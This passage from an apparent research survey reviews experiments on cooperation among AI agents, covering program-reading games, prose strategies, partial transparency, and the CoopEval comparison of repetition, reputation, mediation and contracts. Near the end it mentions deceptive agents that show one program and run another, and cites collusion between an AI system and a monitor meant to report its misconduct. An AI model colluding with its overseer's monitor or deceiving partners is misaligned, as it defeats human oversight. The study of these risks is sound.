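The prompt suggested simple tests, such as counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code or trusting short programs. These tests can identify a cooperative program, but they are easy to fool. For example, a defector could repeat "COOPERATE" throughout its code without ever cooperating. All the programs in these games were trying to cooperate, so the results don't show whether the tests work against deceptive programs.

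### Strategies in public prose

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, August 2026), each player's strategy is a short public document instead of code. One player, the decider, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. This decision can depend on what the other player's document says. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the decider's strategy.

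Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Glass scored an amount v as ln(1 + v), so each extra unit was worth less than the one before. Over the two decisions in a meeting, a player earned 7.54 for keeping everything while the other shared, 6.87 if both shared, 4.11 if neither did and 3.43 for sharing with a player who kept everything. These payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, although the players meet only once.

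| Strategy | Shares with | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
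| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would cooperate with one another | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Strategies that respond to the other player | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Conditional sharers did well because others could see their conditions before deciding. A player lost 0.68 points for each share it gave and gained 3.43, about five times as much, for each share it received. Selfish avoided the loss nine times but received only one share, from Generous. Generous received five shares, because three of the conditional strategies judged that it didn't qualify.

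The setup favoured this outcome because seven of the nine strategies were conditional and players gave up little by sharing compared with what they could gain in return. Glass found that cooperation won out across a wide range of payoffs, but selfish strategies took over when sharing was worth less than half as much as keeping everything.

Documents written in prose avoid the fragility of exact matching but leave room for interpretation, so the results also depend on the model that applies them. When two Mirror strategies meet, their rule is consistent with both sharing or both refusing, and Claude chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 97.5% and 96.3% of all decisions, respectively, so this wasn't peculiar to one model. They disagreed on cases such as whether a strategy was generous enough to deserve punishment.

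#### When two conditional rules collide

Conditional cooperators can punish each other even when both are meant to promote cooperation. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with Generous because indiscriminate sharing rewards selfish players. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. When the two met, each kept everything and earned 4.11 instead of 6.87. The documents that fixed their strategies did not allow an exception, though a player free to decide for itself might have made one.

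When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixes, Cooperation coalition survived and Generous died out in about 80% of them. In the other 20%, Chivalry protected Generous and Cooperation coalition almost disappeared. In both outcomes nearly everyone shared, so the total payoff hardly differed, even though agents following the two rules lost considerable payoff by fighting each other.

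### Knowing only part of the other program

Players in these games could read everything. In practice, one agent might know only which company built the other, or how it behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive a *belief* about the opponent, a list of programs the opponent might be with a probability for each.

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. An adapted version checks every program its opponent might be, adds up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the only information about the opponent is that it comes from a family in which 90% of programs cooperate. The adapted version will cooperate with every member of the family, including the defectors. A player who understands this can submit a defector and earn 5 points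 instead of 3. The original DupocBot can't lose points this way, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved that partial information about the opponent's program doesn't help if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player chooses. Neither player can then reward or punish what the other's program will actually do, so the stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are the same as if neither could see anything. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The researchers compare this to testing a program on a fixed set of inputs, which can't deter bad behaviour on any other input that the program can tell apart from the tests.

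Between these extremes, greater transparency in the prisoner's dilemma experiments increased both the level of cooperation that equilibria could support and the level that selection produced.

A program's default move also matters when it can't prove what its opponent will do. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The two programs are identical except that every C and D is swapped, and Duclaux and colleagues proved that this symmetry forces them to make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would first have to prove that CupodBot cooperates, when CupodBot would in fact be defecting. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, however long a proof each may search for. CupodBot's default therefore lets DupocBot exploit it, even though DupocBot would cooperate with a copy of itself.

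### Comparing repetition with mediators and contracts

Each of these studies tests one way of committing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared binding arrangements with ordinary repetition, using the same models and games. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was instructed in its prompt to maximize its own points.

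The four games were:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma**, in which two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5 and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.
- **Trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.
- **Public goods game** for three players, with contributions multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally.

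Under *repetition*, the same players met again with a continuation probability of 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, and a player saw its current partner's recent record. A second version of reputation also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

Under *mediation*, agents could let a mediator with a public plan move for them. Under *contracts*, they could agree on payments to one another that depended on their moves. Each agent designed a mediator or contract, and all of them voted on the proposals. They then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

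#### Why each can support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives the players that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

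The proof uses the logic of grim trigger throughout. For example, a suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, if one player delegates, the other earns 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by refusing.

A contract can remove the temptation altogether. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. The game becomes:

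| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the partner does, and the payments cancel out if both cooperate. But the theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects, and defection also remains an equilibrium under the other arrangements.

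#### The scores

Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
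| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Binding arrangements did better than repetition on average, but most of their advantage came from the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Repetition did only slightly worse in the prisoner's dilemma and did best in the trust game.

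How hard cooperation is to sustain in theory doesn't explain these differences. Grim trigger needs a continuation probability of at least 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. All of these are below the 0.8 used in the experiments, and repetition worked best in the trust game, which has the highest threshold. Many failures began in the first round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and public goods game, before they had seen another player defect. That round also counted for about a fifth of the score, because the researchers weighted later rounds less to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then.

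The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binding commitments. Agents with mediators or contracts also read one another's proposals and voted on them, which may have helped them settle on the cooperative outcome. Agents in the repeated games did neither. Adding non-binding proposals and a vote to the repeated games would show how much of the gap comes from these steps.

Most failures of mediation occurred at the delegation stage, before any agent was bound. GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently, even to mediators that would have benefited them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Agents accepted the winning contracts more widely, and Tewolde and colleagues say this is why contracts outperformed mediation. A group often needed only one good proposal, so it could benefit from its most capable member's design.

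#### When partners change

Cooperation fell sharply when agents met a new partner each round. Models defected in 80–100% of cases against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, which is hard to explain as reciprocity. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of their explanations.

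A partner's record is hard to interpret by itself, because a partner who defected may have been punishing a defector. The fuller record should help distinguish punishment from unprovoked defection, and the theorem relies on it. In practice, the models cooperated less when they had the fuller record. In further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, longer records also reduced cooperation. So did a higher chance of another round, which should have increased cooperation.

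One defector can also do more damage when partners change. Two agents who keep meeting can establish cooperation whatever the rest of the group does, but an agent with a new partner each round keeps meeting the defectors. The models' conditional cooperation may therefore depend on having a stable partner, although most of the binding arrangements described here also involved a fixed group.

#### When better-scoring models spread

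Tewolde and colleagues next simulated users switching to the models that scored highest. All models started with equal shares of users, and the higher-scoring ones gained share over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | Equal shares of each model | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

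The gap between repetition and the binding arrangements nearly disappeared. In the repeated public goods game, for example, the average payoff rose from 1.17 to 1.50, which is what each player earns when everyone cooperates fully. Against the final population, Claude and both versions of Gemini would each have earned about 1.49 or 1.50, while GPT-5.2 would have earned 1.29.

Each model's behaviour stayed fixed in this simulation while the mix of models changed, and those that cooperated well with one another became more common. The 0.99 is therefore good evidence that some models can sustain cooperation without any commitment, given the right partners. It doesn't show that a given pair of agents would learn to cooperate over time, and the simulation selected from only six players. The researchers could not run the same simulation for reputation, so it remains unclear whether better partners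 would have restored cooperation there.

### What binding costs

A player committed to a fixed strategy can't correct a bad rule. Suppose two players commit to grim trigger for 1,000 rounds, and each move has a 10% chance of being flipped by noise. The chance that at least one move flips is 19% in every round, so punishment will probably begin within the first few rounds and then never end. The players average about 1.3 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. A model choosing each move could detect what had happened and propose a fresh start, but a fixed program can do so only if its author included that option.

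Commitments also bind only if something enforces them. In all of these experiments, the researchers' software ran the programs and made the payments without fail. None tested a mediator that favours one side, a player who refuses to pay, or an agent that shows its partner one program and runs another. The work on partial transparency suggests that the last would be a serious problem, because an agent has no reason to cooperate if its partner can switch programs undetected.

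A binding contract may also be a poor deal for one member, even when the group scores well. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The group cooperated well, so the payments must have moved much of the gain from Claude to others. Claude's figure varied widely between repetitions and rests on few games. Contracts can also be unnecessary. In the stag hunt, where players only have to coordinate on the better of two equilibria, agents averaged 4.79 out of 5 points with repetition and 4.33 with contracts.

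Fixing strategies in advance makes threats credible as well as promises. A player can, for example, threaten to refuse any deal that doesn't give it most of the gains. Cooperation between the players can also harm people outside the game. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, for instance between an AI system and another that is supposed to report its misconduct. From that point of view, letting the two systems read each other's code is dangerous.

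Shorter commitments avoid some of these problems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents committed to a program for ten rounds at a time, so they could replace one that had worked badly. But an agent that can repair its rule between matches can also abandon it, and its partner must rely on the agent's word and past behavior to predict what it will do in the next match.
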